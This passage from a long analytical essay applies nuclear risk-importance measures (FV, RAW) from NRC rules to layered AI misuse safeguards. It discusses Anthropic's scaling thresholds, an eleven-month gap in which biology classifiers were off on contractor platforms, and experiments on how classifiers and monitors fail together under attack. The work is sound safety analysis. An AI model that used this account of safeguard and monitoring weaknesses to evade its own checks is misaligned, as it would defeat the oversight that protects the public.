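| Valve's share of the total | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Result with a relative limit of 0.5% | Low | High |
| Result with a fixed limit of 5 per billion | Low | Low |

Plants using 50.69 apply the 0.5 percent limit to CDF and LERF instead of the risk of death, but the arithmetic is the same. The valve's class under NEI 00-04 can therefore depend on whether the plant sorts it before or after the improvement, while the order makes no difference under the fixed limit.

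The fixed cut-off is also much more lenient than the relative one at a safe plant. After the improvement, the relative cut-off for a component's contribution is 0.125 in a billion, a fortieth of the fixed cut-off. Even at a plant at the overall limit of 500 in a billion, the relative cut-off would be 2.5 in a billion, half the fixed one.

Under a fixed target, a plant can also get credit for backup equipment, as George Apostolakis wanted in 1999. In his example, something goes wrong once in 100 years and a single protection system fails on 1 demand in 100. Suppose the resulting accident gives a dose of 10 rem. With the system, the accident happens once in 10,000 years, and the target allows 25 rem at that frequency. Without it, the accident happens once in 100 years and the target allows only 1 rem, so the plant needs the system.

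If the owner adds an independent second system that is just as reliable, the plant can lose the original and still meet the target. The original system's RAW remains 100, but the designers can now choose which of the two to rely on. They still need one, and may want special treatment for the other as defense in depth.

The disadvantage is that fixed limits depend on accurate absolute numbers. Suppose analysts estimate a plant's total accident frequency at 25 in a billion and a pump's contribution at 1 in a billion, which puts the pump below the fixed cut-off of 5 in a billion. If they have underestimated every accident frequency tenfold, the true figures are 250 and 10. The plant still meets the overall limit, but the pump should have counted as significant. Its share is 4 percent in both cases, so a relative limit would have identified it as significant despite the error.

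This matters most for new designs, which have little or no operating history. NEI 18-04 partly compensates by comparing high-end estimates of accident frequency and dose with the target and by requiring a separate review of defense in depth. But high-end estimates cover only the uncertainties that analysts have thought of.

### Safety significance in Part 53

Part 53 of the NRC's regulations, which took effect on April 29, 2026, makes a similar three-way division part of federal law. Congress had told the agency in 2019 to create a licensing framework for advanced reactors. The NRC said in the final rule that it had developed its existing licensing requirements mainly for reactors cooled by ordinary water. Applicants can use Part 53 for any type of commercial reactor, or they can still choose the older rules.

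Its middle class, "non-safety-related but safety-significant", covers components that the plant relies on for defense in depth or for functions that matter to risk, and that warrant special treatment. Components outside the two significant classes need no special treatment.

Designers must set performance requirements, called functional design criteria, for both safety-significant classes. They use the criteria for safety-related components to show that the plant meets the safety criteria for design-basis accidents, and those for the middle class to show that it meets the criteria for other events, including rarer ones. A gas turbine generator in a new plant could therefore have explicit performance requirements from the start, while its RISC-2 equivalent at an older plant gets extra attention only if the owner adopts 50.69.

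Part 53 still applies the Appendix B quality assurance rules to safety-related components. The NRC proposed an alternative to those rules about two months after Part 53 took effect.

### Appendix T and the July proposal

On July 1, 2026, the agency released a 553-page proposal with 17 sets of changes to reactor licensing, under docket NRC-2025-0975. The proposal responds to Executive Order 14300, in which President Trump directed the agency in May 2025 to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations. The most important change for sorting components is a new Appendix T, a voluntary alternative to Appendix B.

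The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* lists the complaints about Appendix B that prompted it. Commenters said that the appendix had not changed substantively since 1970, did not explicitly cover software or 3D printing, and made it hard to reduce quality assurance for low-risk work. They also said that many ordinary suppliers did not know its requirements and that it did not match international standards.

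Appendix T draws on ISO 19443, an international standard that adapts the widely used ISO 9001 quality system for nuclear suppliers. Appendix T has 11 general criteria, compared with 18 in Appendix B, and separate requirements for software. An applicant's quality program would have to cover both safety-related components and the middle class from Part 53, with standards "commensurate with the importance of the safety functions" the components perform. The applicant would work out how to grade the requirements, and the NRC would have to approve the program and any later changes.

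The proposed grading is close to the idea behind 50.69, but the proposal sets no importance threshold. The grading also resembles General Design Criterion 1, which already tied quality standards to importance when South Texas asked for its exemption. The proposal's practical effect would depend heavily on what grading the NRC accepts in the first few applications.

Existing plants could not switch to Appendix T. It would be available only to applicants for new construction permits and operating licenses, and only under three conditions:

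- The plant must repeat a design that somebody has already built and operated at commercial scale, in the United States or abroad. The application must name this reference plant.
- Any differences from the reference plant must leave the components' classification, design, manufacture, construction and operation unchanged.
- The application must include the procedures for carrying out the quality program.

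In return, the NRC might stop overseeing the applicant's suppliers. Its inspectors visit suppliers of a first plant partly because design details and quality procedures are often unfinished when the agency reviews the application. The NRC reasons that for a repeat plant, the design is complete and the agency has already checked the manufacturing methods.

That is a good reason to do fewer design checks, but a weaker reason to stop visiting factories. A supplier can make a bad batch with an approved method, and the same batch could go to several plants of the same design. The NRC expects applicants to have a way to notice and correct any component that turns out less reliable than at the reference plant. Applicants would need enough data from that plant to make the comparison, but the proposed definition of a repeat plant does not set a minimum period of operation.

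Suppose the reference plant has 100 similar valves, tests each once a year, and has run for two years. If the valves fail once in 1,000 tests on average, the chance of seeing no failures in those 200 tests is about 82 percent. If they fail five times as often, the chance is still about 37 percent. Two years without a failure would be weak evidence about the valves' reliability, even before any change to supplier oversight.

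### Changes to the events themselves

The July proposal would also affect an earlier step in classification, the choice of design-basis events. The NRC wants to define "design basis event" and "beyond design basis event" in its general regulations, with draft guidance that sorts events by numerical thresholds. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the agency calls this choice a "critical prerequisite" because the events chosen determine which components need stricter treatment.

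In 1998, Travers had left changes to the design-basis accidents to Option 3, while Option 2 changed only the treatment of components. The new definitions would apply mainly to future applications, so a future light-water reactor might have fewer unimportant safety-related components to reclassify under 50.69. Existing plants would keep their current event lists unless they got approval to adopt the new definitions.

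Existing plants can already make some changes without prior NRC approval if these cause no more than a "minimal increase" in the likelihood of accidents or equipment malfunctions. Under the proposal, they could use their risk models to show this by calculating the changes in CDF and LERF, as long as they also maintained defense in depth and safety margins. The model must cover the proposed change, and the NRC must have accepted the model for an earlier application. A plant could therefore use a model it developed for 50.69 in many other decisions.

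### Earthquakes and reporting in the September proposal

In September 2026 the NRC released another proposal, under docket NRC-2025-1138. It includes "a more risk-informed, graded approach" to earthquake design and revised requirements for reporting defects and nonemergency events, according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026). The proposal would also change how the NRC decides whether to impose new requirements on existing plants.

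Graded earthquake design could go further than 50.69. Under 50.69, a RISC-3 valve must still withstand the earthquake in the plant's design. If that design requirement were itself graded, a less important component could have to withstand only a weaker earthquake.

The NRC's draft siting guidance, part of the July proposal, is an example of such grading. Analysts estimate the dose from an accident in which nothing reduces the release, then use that dose to place the site in one of five categories. The NRC ties these to earthquake design categories. Like the method used to sort pipes at Arkansas Nuclear One, this one starts with the consequences of failure and uses fixed limits.

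Section 50.69 already exempts low-ranked components from defect reports and from reports of events that affect only those components. If the reporting changes also reduce these reports for other equipment, the NRC will have less information about suppliers whose parts go into both groups. That depends on which reports the final rule drops, and some of the changes may only clarify existing duties.

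### What would change in 50.69

The July proposal would change one cross-reference in 50.69. The NRC plans to move its requirements for vents in the reactor cooling system to a different section, and 50.69 would cite the new number. The four classes, the RISC-3 requirements and the conditions for sorting would stay as they are. Elsewhere in the proposal, the NRC mentions 50.69 as a precedent for letting plants choose a risk-informed alternative.

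The NRC's list of the main changes in the September proposal does not mention 50.69. The full text could still contain a small amendment to the rule, but the list would probably have included a major revision.

Neither proposal appears to have become a final rule by early December 2026. Comments on the July proposal closed on August 31, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). NRC Chairman Ho Nieh expected the Commission to review a final version around the end of the year or early in 2027. For the September proposal, the NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) gave a November 23 target for the final rule, but that schedule assumed the agency would publish the proposal in May.

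The NRC issued a different final rule in October. It makes it easier for applicants to use earlier Department of Energy or Department of War safety reviews of demonstration reactors. It does not adopt Appendix T or the September changes.

### The case for the changes and the questions from Congress

Nieh argues that the old regulations have not kept up with new technology or the country's energy needs. He calls it inefficient and unpredictable to make applicants seek exemptions from rules written for other kinds of reactor, and he wants them to have several routes to a license instead. The NRC estimates that the July proposal would save the agency and industry $1.86 billion before discounting, or $802 million with future savings discounted at 7 percent a year. The estimate covers the whole package and does not separate out the savings from Appendix T.

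Nieh also warned that a useful risk-informed program could be formally available but too hard to use, which would discourage later applicants. The slow adoption of 50.69 supports his concern.

Industry's arguments for Appendix T mainly concern suppliers and repeat construction. A company that already follows an international quality standard could sell to a nuclear plant without building a separate program for the US rules. At least for new plants, this could reduce the problem Wysor and Lee raised of suppliers leaving the nuclear business.

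The number of simultaneous rule changes is a difficulty even for supporters. The NRC had proposed eight rules with comment periods in July and August. In the *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*, Judi Greenwald, president of the pro-nuclear Nuclear Innovation Alliance, called the summer "extraordinarily busy" for both the agency and those it regulates.

On September 18, Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, the senior minority members of the subcommittees that oversee the NRC's budget, asked Nieh how the changes would work together. In their letter, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), they counted 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents. They supported efficient, risk-informed regulation but doubted that the NRC had adequately evaluated the combined effect on safety and independent oversight.

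Their most specific objections concern radiation protection, and they do not mention 50.69 or Appendix T. But several of their 17 requests would also apply to lighter quality assurance. They asked how the NRC decides that a revised requirement protects people as well as the old one, what baseline data it will use to measure changes in safety, and what results would make it restore a requirement. They also asked for staff objections and letters from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. That committee had been one of the most persistent technical critics of 50.69, and the NRC's February schedule listed a separate rulemaking to rescind some of its functions. The committee was still recruiting a new member in July.

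Reviewing each rule change separately may not be enough, as an invented example shows. Suppose a supplier inspection, a defect-reporting system and an inspection at the plant each miss 1 bad batch of parts in 10. If the checks are independent, 1 bad batch in 1,000 gets past all three. If three rule changes each double the miss rate of a different check, a review of any one change would predict twice as many missed batches, but the three changes together would produce eight times as many.

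The NRC's actual changes may have much smaller effects, and some may improve safety by directing attention to more important equipment. But they affect the same kinds of checks. Appendix T could end NRC oversight of some suppliers, and the September proposal would revise defect reporting. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis, the Commission has also approved the cut of about 38 percent in safety inspections described earlier. Under 50.69, a plant must add up the risk from all the systems it has sorted before it relaxes the treatment of another one. Murray and Kaptur were asking the NRC for a similar accounting of its own rule changes.

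## How assurance for AI safeguards is set now

A plant that uses 10 CFR 50.69 decides how much proof it needs for each component. AI developers mostly make that decision for a whole package of safeguards, based on what the model can do. If tests suggest that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer applies classifiers, access controls, monitoring and other measures, then argues that the package is strong enough. This approach is closer to the old safety-related class than to 50.69, because a listed danger triggers the full set of measures without ranking them by how much each one affects the risk.

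### Anthropic's capability thresholds

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which set out levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

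Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, has four thresholds:

| Threshold | What triggers it | Anthropic's main plans |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) | The model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use them | Classifiers, access controls, red-teaming, bug bounties, threat intelligence and security controls |
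| Novel chemical or biological weapons (CB-2) | The model could replace the scarce experts needed to develop them | Protections at least as strong, covering more kinds of use |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | People rely heavily on a model that has enough access and ability to carry out serious sabotage | Regular reports on the model's capabilities and behavior, the monitoring and the level of risk |
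| Automated research | AI could replace the company's research staff at a competitive cost, or dramatically speeds up AI progress | Security research, full logs of critical AI development, alignment assessments and outside review |

In red-teaming, testers try to get past the safeguards. A bug bounty pays outsiders who find a way.

Anthropic no longer lists the exact controls that future models will need, because it found such lists "overly rigid". It now asks for a strong argument that the risk is low. It also separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It says it cannot promise to follow those recommendations alone, because if one careful developer paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. A model's capabilities still trigger safeguards, but the consequences of crossing a capability threshold are less fixed than they were in 2023.

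Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on September 1, shows how assurance is set for the safeguards on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model. Anyone can use Fable. Mythos has looser biology and cybersecurity safeguards, and only users Anthropic has vetted can use it.

Much of the biology evidence in the card is about what the model can do:

- On a test of virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts.
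- On two long virology tasks, it scored 0.81 and 0.87, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable.
- On a test of designing DNA fragments that avoid commercial screening, it met all the criteria for only 1 of 10 pathogens.
- Biology experts who worked with it gave it a median score of 2 out of 4 for usefulness, meaning that it saved them meaningful time.

Anthropic was not fully confident that the model had crossed CB-1, but assumed as a precaution that it had. It therefore applied the package of safeguards for that threshold, and gave a single verdict on the whole package, that it makes catastrophic risk in this category "low, but still not negligible". Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, but still applied some wider restrictions on biology research.

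The thresholds leave a lot to judgment. In November 2026, Anthropic decided that the next version, Mythos 5.2, had not crossed CB-2 either. In one exercise, graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without the model, up from 8.4 days for an earlier model. The commentator Mowshowitz agreed with the decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) but wanted to know what number would have crossed the threshold. The FV limit of 0.005 also has little theoretical basis, but a plant knows the limit before it calculates a component's FV.

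Anthropic can also change the thresholds. Until May 2026, CB-2 covered models that could "significantly help" people develop novel weapons. It now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, its models may give significant help but do not meet the new definition. Anthropic says the new wording fits the threat better, and the wider restrictions on Mythos 5.1 suggest that the change did not simply remove protection. But a nuclear plant needs the NRC's approval to change its sorting method, while Anthropic needs only its own board's approval, in consultation with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company.

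Anthropic's leaders also judge whether the safeguards are adequate. Every three to six months the company publishes a Risk Report on its models, its safeguards and the remaining risk. The chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" approve each report. The policy requires an outside review only when a report covers a model past the automated research threshold and omits so much that readers cannot judge its conclusions. The Trust can request a review at other times, but as of August 2026 it had not done so. About once a year, an outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the safeguards work.

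METR, an outside evaluation group, saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its risk report and received answers to more than two dozen questions. The resulting *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covered automated research, not the safeguards against misuse.

### Eleven months without the classifiers

A judgment about a whole package of safeguards can miss failures like the one Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report. According to The Next Web, from May 2025 to April 2026 the company's biology classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, often without checks that could have stopped the kind of person CB-1 is about.

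The cause was a setting meant for internal use. It turned off the blocking and also the logging, so nobody could review suspicious exchanges later without going back to the raw transcripts. Nuclear engineers would call this a common-cause failure. Anthropic (2026) had described its planned safeguards in October 2024 as four layers, each meant to catch misuse that got past the others:

- access controls
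- classifiers that screen requests and answers immediately
- slower monitoring of completed exchanges
- detection of new jailbreaks (ways around the safeguards), followed by a rapid response

On these platforms, one setting disabled the immediate screening and cut off the records that later review relied on. The access controls were also weak.

Anthropic then used another model to search every message people had sent on the platforms during this period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, all but 62 of which came from the company's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly reassuring, although staff would not have seen anything the model failed to flag. Anthropic thought the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, but it now thought it more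 likely that similar problems existed elsewhere. It raised its February risk rating from "very low" to "low".

Better testing of the classifiers would not have found this problem. Suppose they stop 99 of 100 dangerous requests wherever they run, but 1 dangerous request in 100 arrives where they are switched off. Then 1.99 percent of dangerous requests get past them, about twice the 1 percent measured in tests. Nuclear risk models count the time a pump is out of service separately from its failures to start. An AI safeguard likewise needs evidence of both how often it is off and how often it fails while running.

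### The EU code of practice

Developers can use the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The European Commission says the code's safety and security chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk". Signing the code is voluntary, but providers must meet their obligations under the Act whether or not they sign. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework that covers the code and a California law on frontier AI.

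Stronger requirements again depend on capability. Providers must define measurable risk tiers in advance, based on what a model can do. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, points out that providers choose how much risk is acceptable, but must do so before deciding whether to release a particular model. They are supposed to release it only if every systemic risk is acceptable. Choosing in advance limits last-minute changes, but two providers with equally risky models could still reach different verdicts. By contrast, the NRC's limits on added risk are the same for every plant with a similar CDF and LERF.

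The commitments reproduced in *AI Act Documents* require "appropriate" safety measures throughout a model's life to keep the risks acceptable, such as filtering the training data, changing the model's behavior and giving users access in stages. Gilbert + Tobin, a law firm, explains that before release, a provider must assess how far its safeguards reduce each risk and leave a margin for weaknesses in its tests and safeguards. The provider must also give the EU's AI Office a report on the model before putting it on the market, according to BCLP, another law firm. A regulator therefore at least receives the provider's argument before release, which Anthropic's own policy does not require.

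The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) says that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced one can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk. A developer who wanted to use a cheaper, less advanced test for a minor safeguard would find this much harder to satisfy than 50.69's limit on added risk, because showing that the safeguard contributes little to the risk does not rule the risk out.

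### Safety cases

Developers increasingly present their evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which takes its definition from a British military standard, describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an "inability" case, the developer argues that the model is not capable enough to need strong safeguards. If tests show dangerous capabilities, the developer needs a "control" case, arguing that the safeguards keep the risk tolerably low. Here too, the model's capability triggers the need for strong safeguards, and the developer supplies whatever evidence the argument needs. The paper mainly covers technical methods, not who has to accept the finished case.

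*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could argue that a model with safeguards does not raise the risk of some large-scale harm above a threshold. The developer breaks this claim into smaller ones that it can test. Red-teamers try to get past the safeguards to estimate how much effort this takes, and the developer uses a quantitative model to estimate how much misuse that effort would deter. The developer keeps updating the estimates after release, because people may find easier ways around the safeguards.

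The argument also has to allow time for repairs. The paper assumes one month, which it describes as an arbitrary stand-in for the time a developer would need. Suppose the threshold is a 10 in 10,000 chance of the harm per year, and the current estimate is 4 in 10,000. If the risk doubled every month as a new jailbreak spread, it would reach 8 in 10,000 after one month and 16 in 10,000 after two. The developer would stay below the threshold if the fix took one month, but not if it took two.

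A good safety case makes clear what each safeguard is for. For example, a developer might support the main claim with these smaller ones:

| Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| Few people could get past the classifiers | Red-teaming |
| Monitoring would catch most of those who did | Tests with planted examples |
| The company would learn of new jailbreaks in time | Bug bounty results and past response times |
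| The safeguards run wherever people can use the model | Checks of the settings on every platform |

The danger is that the developer leaves out a claim. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argued that the company's safeguards together met its standard for the first models to need them. The gap on the contractor platforms began the same month. According to The Next Web, the Risk Report of February 2026 had not considered those platforms as a source of risk. An outside reviewer who checked only the claims in the argument could easily have missed the problem too.

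Developers also do not have to state in a safety case how much the result depends on each claim. Unless the developer has quantified the argument, a reader cannot tell whether the risk would rise by 1 percent or tenfold if the first claim in the table were half wrong.

### Risk estimates in words and numbers

Few developers seem to have put numbers on such arguments. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes the usual practice as comparing a model's test results with capability thresholds, without estimating the risk.

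According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's August report divides misalignment risk, the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions, into three factors: the probability of a problem, the harm it would cause, and the fraction of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. Mowshowitz accepts the formula as true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure the factors.

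The main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) give likelihoods in words. For example, the report calls one kind of hidden misalignment "very unlikely" and the harm from it "somewhat likely to be mitigated". If one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1 in 100 and another takes it to mean 1 in 1,000, their risk estimates will differ tenfold. The chemical and biological part of the report, where safeguards against misuse matter most, is even less formal, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026).

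Researchers have begun to adapt nuclear-style methods to AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) gives assessors a systematic way to search for hazards and trace chains of cause and effect, both forward (for example, from a capability to the harm that could follow) and backward (from a harm to what would have to happen first). It includes guidance on handling uncertainty and recording the reasons for each estimate, and a workbook that takes assessors through the process. The framework makes their judgments easier to check, but it does not supply the failure data that a nuclear analyst would have for a common type of pump.

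The nonprofit SaferAI has gone further with cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses six steps:

1. Choose a set of representative attack scenarios.
2. Build a risk model for each one.
3. Estimate the risk with little or no use of AI, from threat intelligence, past cases and expert review. The result is a Bayesian network, which links the probabilities of causes and effects.
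4. Choose indicators of how much AI might help attackers, such as a model's score on a hacking benchmark.
5. Estimate how those scores would change each factor in the risk model.
6. Combine the estimates from different experts and carry them through the model to a total.

A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), sets out the general method. It cites a textbook on probabilistic risk analysis and work on expert judgment about critical infrastructure.

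The inputs vary in quality. The estimates for cyberattacks without AI are probably the best, because such attacks are common and leave records, but only one expert reviewed each of those models. For the effect of AI, nine experts took part in a Delphi study, in which experts make estimates, compare them and revise them. Language models also produced estimates, and one expert checked all of these for implausible values. That expert could catch an absurd number but would have had trouble spotting a plausible one that was three times too high. AI risk models have no equivalent of the outside review that 50.69 requires for a plant's PRA.

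There is no general figure for how uncertain such results are, but the uncertainty can grow quickly when a model multiplies several estimates. Suppose a scenario depends on the number of attackers, the attacks each one makes, the chance of success and the damage per success. Experts are 90 percent sure that each estimate is within a factor of 3 of the truth:

| How the four errors are related | 90 percent range for the total |
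|---|---|
| Independent of one another | From a ninth of the estimate to 9 times the estimate |
| All in the same direction and equally large | From an eighty-first of the estimate to 81 times the estimate |

In the first row, the errors follow a lognormal distribution, a common assumption for quantities that are multiplied together. Real errors probably fall between the two rows, since experts read the same reports and language models learn from much of the same text. Even in the better case, the top of the range is 81 times the bottom.

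These models have a more basic limitation for sorting safeguards. SaferAI's six steps estimate how much AI adds to the risk, but none estimates how often a particular classifier or monitoring system would fail. An analyst would need that failure rate to calculate the safeguard's FV.

### Whether anyone ranks safeguards by importance

None of these frameworks, safety cases or risk models proposes ranking AI safeguards by their share of the risk and using the ranking to decide how much evidence each one needs. Nobody appears to have published such a proposal elsewhere, although a developer could be using such a ranking internally.

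The closest existing practice is to vary the requirements by user. Anthropic began to allow different levels of safeguards for different deployments in October 2024, according to its policy's change log. Systems open to everyone had to pass intensive red-teaming. A combination of access controls and monitoring was enough for Anthropic's own staff, safety testers and sufficiently trusted users.

Lighter treatment for trusted users is a sensible way to save effort if those users really are less likely to cause harm. But it depends more heavily on vetting and monitoring, so those two safeguards need better evidence than they would elsewhere. The contractor platforms were weak on both vetting and monitoring.

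## Applying the nuclear tiering to AI misuse safeguards

AI developers usually put several safeguards between a user and dangerous help. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, lists model alignment, isolated test environments, blocking safeguards and monitoring. It calls this defense in depth, as nuclear regulators do. If the layers fail independently, the chance that an attack gets past all of them is the product of their miss rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives this formula and remarks that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". FV and RAW measure the safety importance of each pump or valve in a plant, and the same formulas can be applied to safeguards.

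### Three safeguards in one chain

The failure probabilities in this example are invented and only illustrate the method. Suppose someone gets dangerous help from a model only if three safeguards all fail:

- refusal training, which teaches the model to decline and fails on 30 percent of dangerous attempts
- a classifier, which screens requests and answers and misses 10 percent
- account monitoring, which looks for suspicious users and misses 50 percent

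If the failures are independent, the chance of success is 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.015, or 15 attempts in 1,000. In nuclear terms there is a single cut set, and it contains all three safeguards. Each safeguard therefore has an FV of 1, and each RAW is at its ceiling of 1/p. The last two columns add another way to misuse the model, which these safeguards do not cover:

| Safeguard | This route only | Plus a route with 9 times the risk | Plus a route with 999 times the risk |
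|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | FV 1, RAW 3.3 | FV 0.1, RAW 1.2 | FV 0.001, RAW 1.002 |
| Classifier | FV 1, RAW 10 | FV 0.1, RAW 1.9 | FV 0.001, RAW 1.009 |
| Account monitoring | FV 1, RAW 2 | FV 0.1, RAW 1.1 | FV 0.001, RAW 1.001 |
| Result under the nuclear limits | All high | All high | All low |

With one route, every FV is 200 times the limit, so all three safeguards rank high. This ranking is accurate, because halving any one of the failure rates would halve successful misuse, but it does not help a developer choose between the safeguards. RAW is more useful here because it shows that losing the classifier would make successful misuse ten times as frequent, while losing the monitoring would only double it.

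Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, ran an experiment that comes close to measuring RAW directly. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open model, and attacked it with an automated search on 100 harmful requests:

| Safeguards in place | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| All seven | 2% |
| All except the classifier | 57% |
| Only the classifier | 3% |

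Removing the classifier made attacks succeed about 25 times as often. Removing the other six safeguards together made so little difference that it could have been chance. On this evidence, a developer could reasonably spend most of its testing effort on the classifier. The other six might not be worth keeping, because the full set refused 83 of 100 harmless prompts, compared with 26 for the classifier alone.

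These results depended on the type of attack, however. A second kind of search, with a thirtieth of the budget, got past the classifier 19 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for the first. One of the six minor safeguards, a text filter, blocked none of the prompts from the first search but every prompt from another type of attack. A developer who tested the filter against only one type of attack could have put it in the wrong tier.

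### When another route dominates

The other route in the example could be a platform where the safeguards are switched off, or a stolen copy of the model. Once this other route carries more than 199 times the risk of the first, the three safeguards fall below the FV limit, even though they still let through 15 attempts in 1,000.

Relaxing them at that point could increase misuse later. Suppose lighter assurance doubles each failure rate, to 0.6, 0.2 and 1. While a route with 999 times the risk stays open, total misuse rises by only 0.7 percent. If the developer then closes that route without sorting the safeguards again, 12 percent of the remaining attempts succeed instead of 1.5 percent.

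The ranking also depends on which models' misuse the developer counts. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares four leading models under identical conditions. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. If Anthropic counted the misuse of every company's models, its own safeguards would affect only a small share of the total, because attackers have easier options. Each developer could then cite the others as a reason to relax its safeguards. A nuclear plant's risk model covers only that plant, and an AI version would need a similar boundary.

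Fixed limits, like those for some new reactors, would avoid part of this problem, because the first route contributes the same amount in every column. But the developer would need believable estimates of how many people attempt misuse and how often the safeguards fail.

### One technique that defeats all three

Now return to the single route and add a 5 percent chance that one technique, such as a new jailbreak, gets past all three safeguards at once. The chance that an attempt succeeds becomes:

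0.05 + 0.95 × 0.015 = 0.064

The risk is now 0.064, more than four times the earlier figure of 0.015. Without the technique it would drop back to 0.015, so the technique accounts for 77 percent of the risk. If the technique always worked, every attempt would succeed, so its RAW is 1 / 0.064, or 15.6.

| Event | FV | RAW |
|---|---|---|
| One technique defeats all three | 0.77 | 15.6 |
| Refusal training fails separately | 0.22 | 1.5 |
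| Classifier fails separately | 0.22 | 3.0 |
| Account monitoring fails separately | 0.22 | 1.2 |

The event behind most of the misuse has a RAW below NEI's common-cause limit of 20. Its RAW could never exceed that limit, because an event with a probability of 0.05 has a RAW of at most 20. A technique that worked only 1 time in 100 would exceed the limit, with a RAW of about 40, even though it would do less harm.

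The shared technique also changes where extra effort is most useful. Halving the chance of the shared technique would reduce successful misuse by 38 percent, while halving the classifier's separate failures would now reduce it by only 11 percent.

Real safeguards do tend to fail together. For two safeguards that see the same request, Alotaibi and Ahmed give the exact chance that both fail:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

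p₁ and p₂ are the two failure probabilities, and ρ is the correlation between the failures. For the refusal training and classifier in the example, the result is 0.03 if ρ is 0 and 0.071 if ρ is 0.3. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites an earlier test of seven safeguard layers in which the measurable correlations ranged from 0.30 to 0.75. The paper also reports correlated errors between AI judges from different vendors, so buying from several suppliers does not guarantee independence.

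When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the six safeguards without the classifier, 57 percent of attacks succeeded, compared with the 47 percent predicted from measuring each safeguard separately. Some harmful requests were easier to get answered than others, and this explained 71 percent of the association between pairs of safeguards other than the classifier. Similar designs therefore do not seem to be the main reason that safeguards failed on the same requests. On a second model that refused more readily, however, differences between requests explained only 34 percent of the association.

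In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) found that each of seven monitors was 1.1 to 6.4 times as likely to catch a request the model would have refused as one it answered. Of the 21 pairs of monitors, 15 missed the same requests more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

This matters because a classifier adds protection only when refusal training fails. Suppose the example's classifier still catches 90 percent of dangerous requests overall, but is 1.4 times as likely to catch those the model refuses as those it answers. It then misses about 30 percent of the dangerous requests the model answers. The chance that all three safeguards fail rises from 0.015 to about 0.045, even though each safeguard's measured failure rate is unchanged.

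### Why the nuclear limits do not transfer

Engineers chose the nuclear limits for plants with thousands of components, most of which rarely fail, and a great many separate accident sequences. An AI model may have only a handful of safeguards, and a determined attacker can defeat some of them often. This affects each limit differently:

- **FV of 0.005.** In a short chain, this limit ranks every safeguard high. If a much riskier route exists elsewhere, it can rank them all low.
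- **RAW of 2.** This limit affects the result only for components that fail less than about 1 time in 200. The example's safeguards all fail far more often, and so did Alotaibi and Ahmed's best one.
- **Common-cause RAW of 20.** This limit cannot flag a shared failure with a probability of 0.05 or more.
- **Group test factor of 3 to 5.** Tripling the monitoring's failure rate gives 1.5, which is impossible for a probability. If analysts cap it at 1 and triple the other two, successful misuse becomes 18 times as frequent.

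The formulas still work, and RAW in particular can show which safeguard's loss would increase the risk of misuse most. A developer would have to set new limits, preferably based on a level of misuse it had decided to accept.

### How AI compares with the rule's conditions

The NRC allows a plant to use its ranking only if the plant meets several other conditions. AI developers could satisfy some of these more easily than others:

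| Nuclear condition | Nearest AI equivalent |
|---|---|
| A risk model that outsiders have reviewed against endorsed criteria | Risk models that rely heavily on expert estimates, with no endorsed criteria |
| Failure data | Red-teaming results in several different units |
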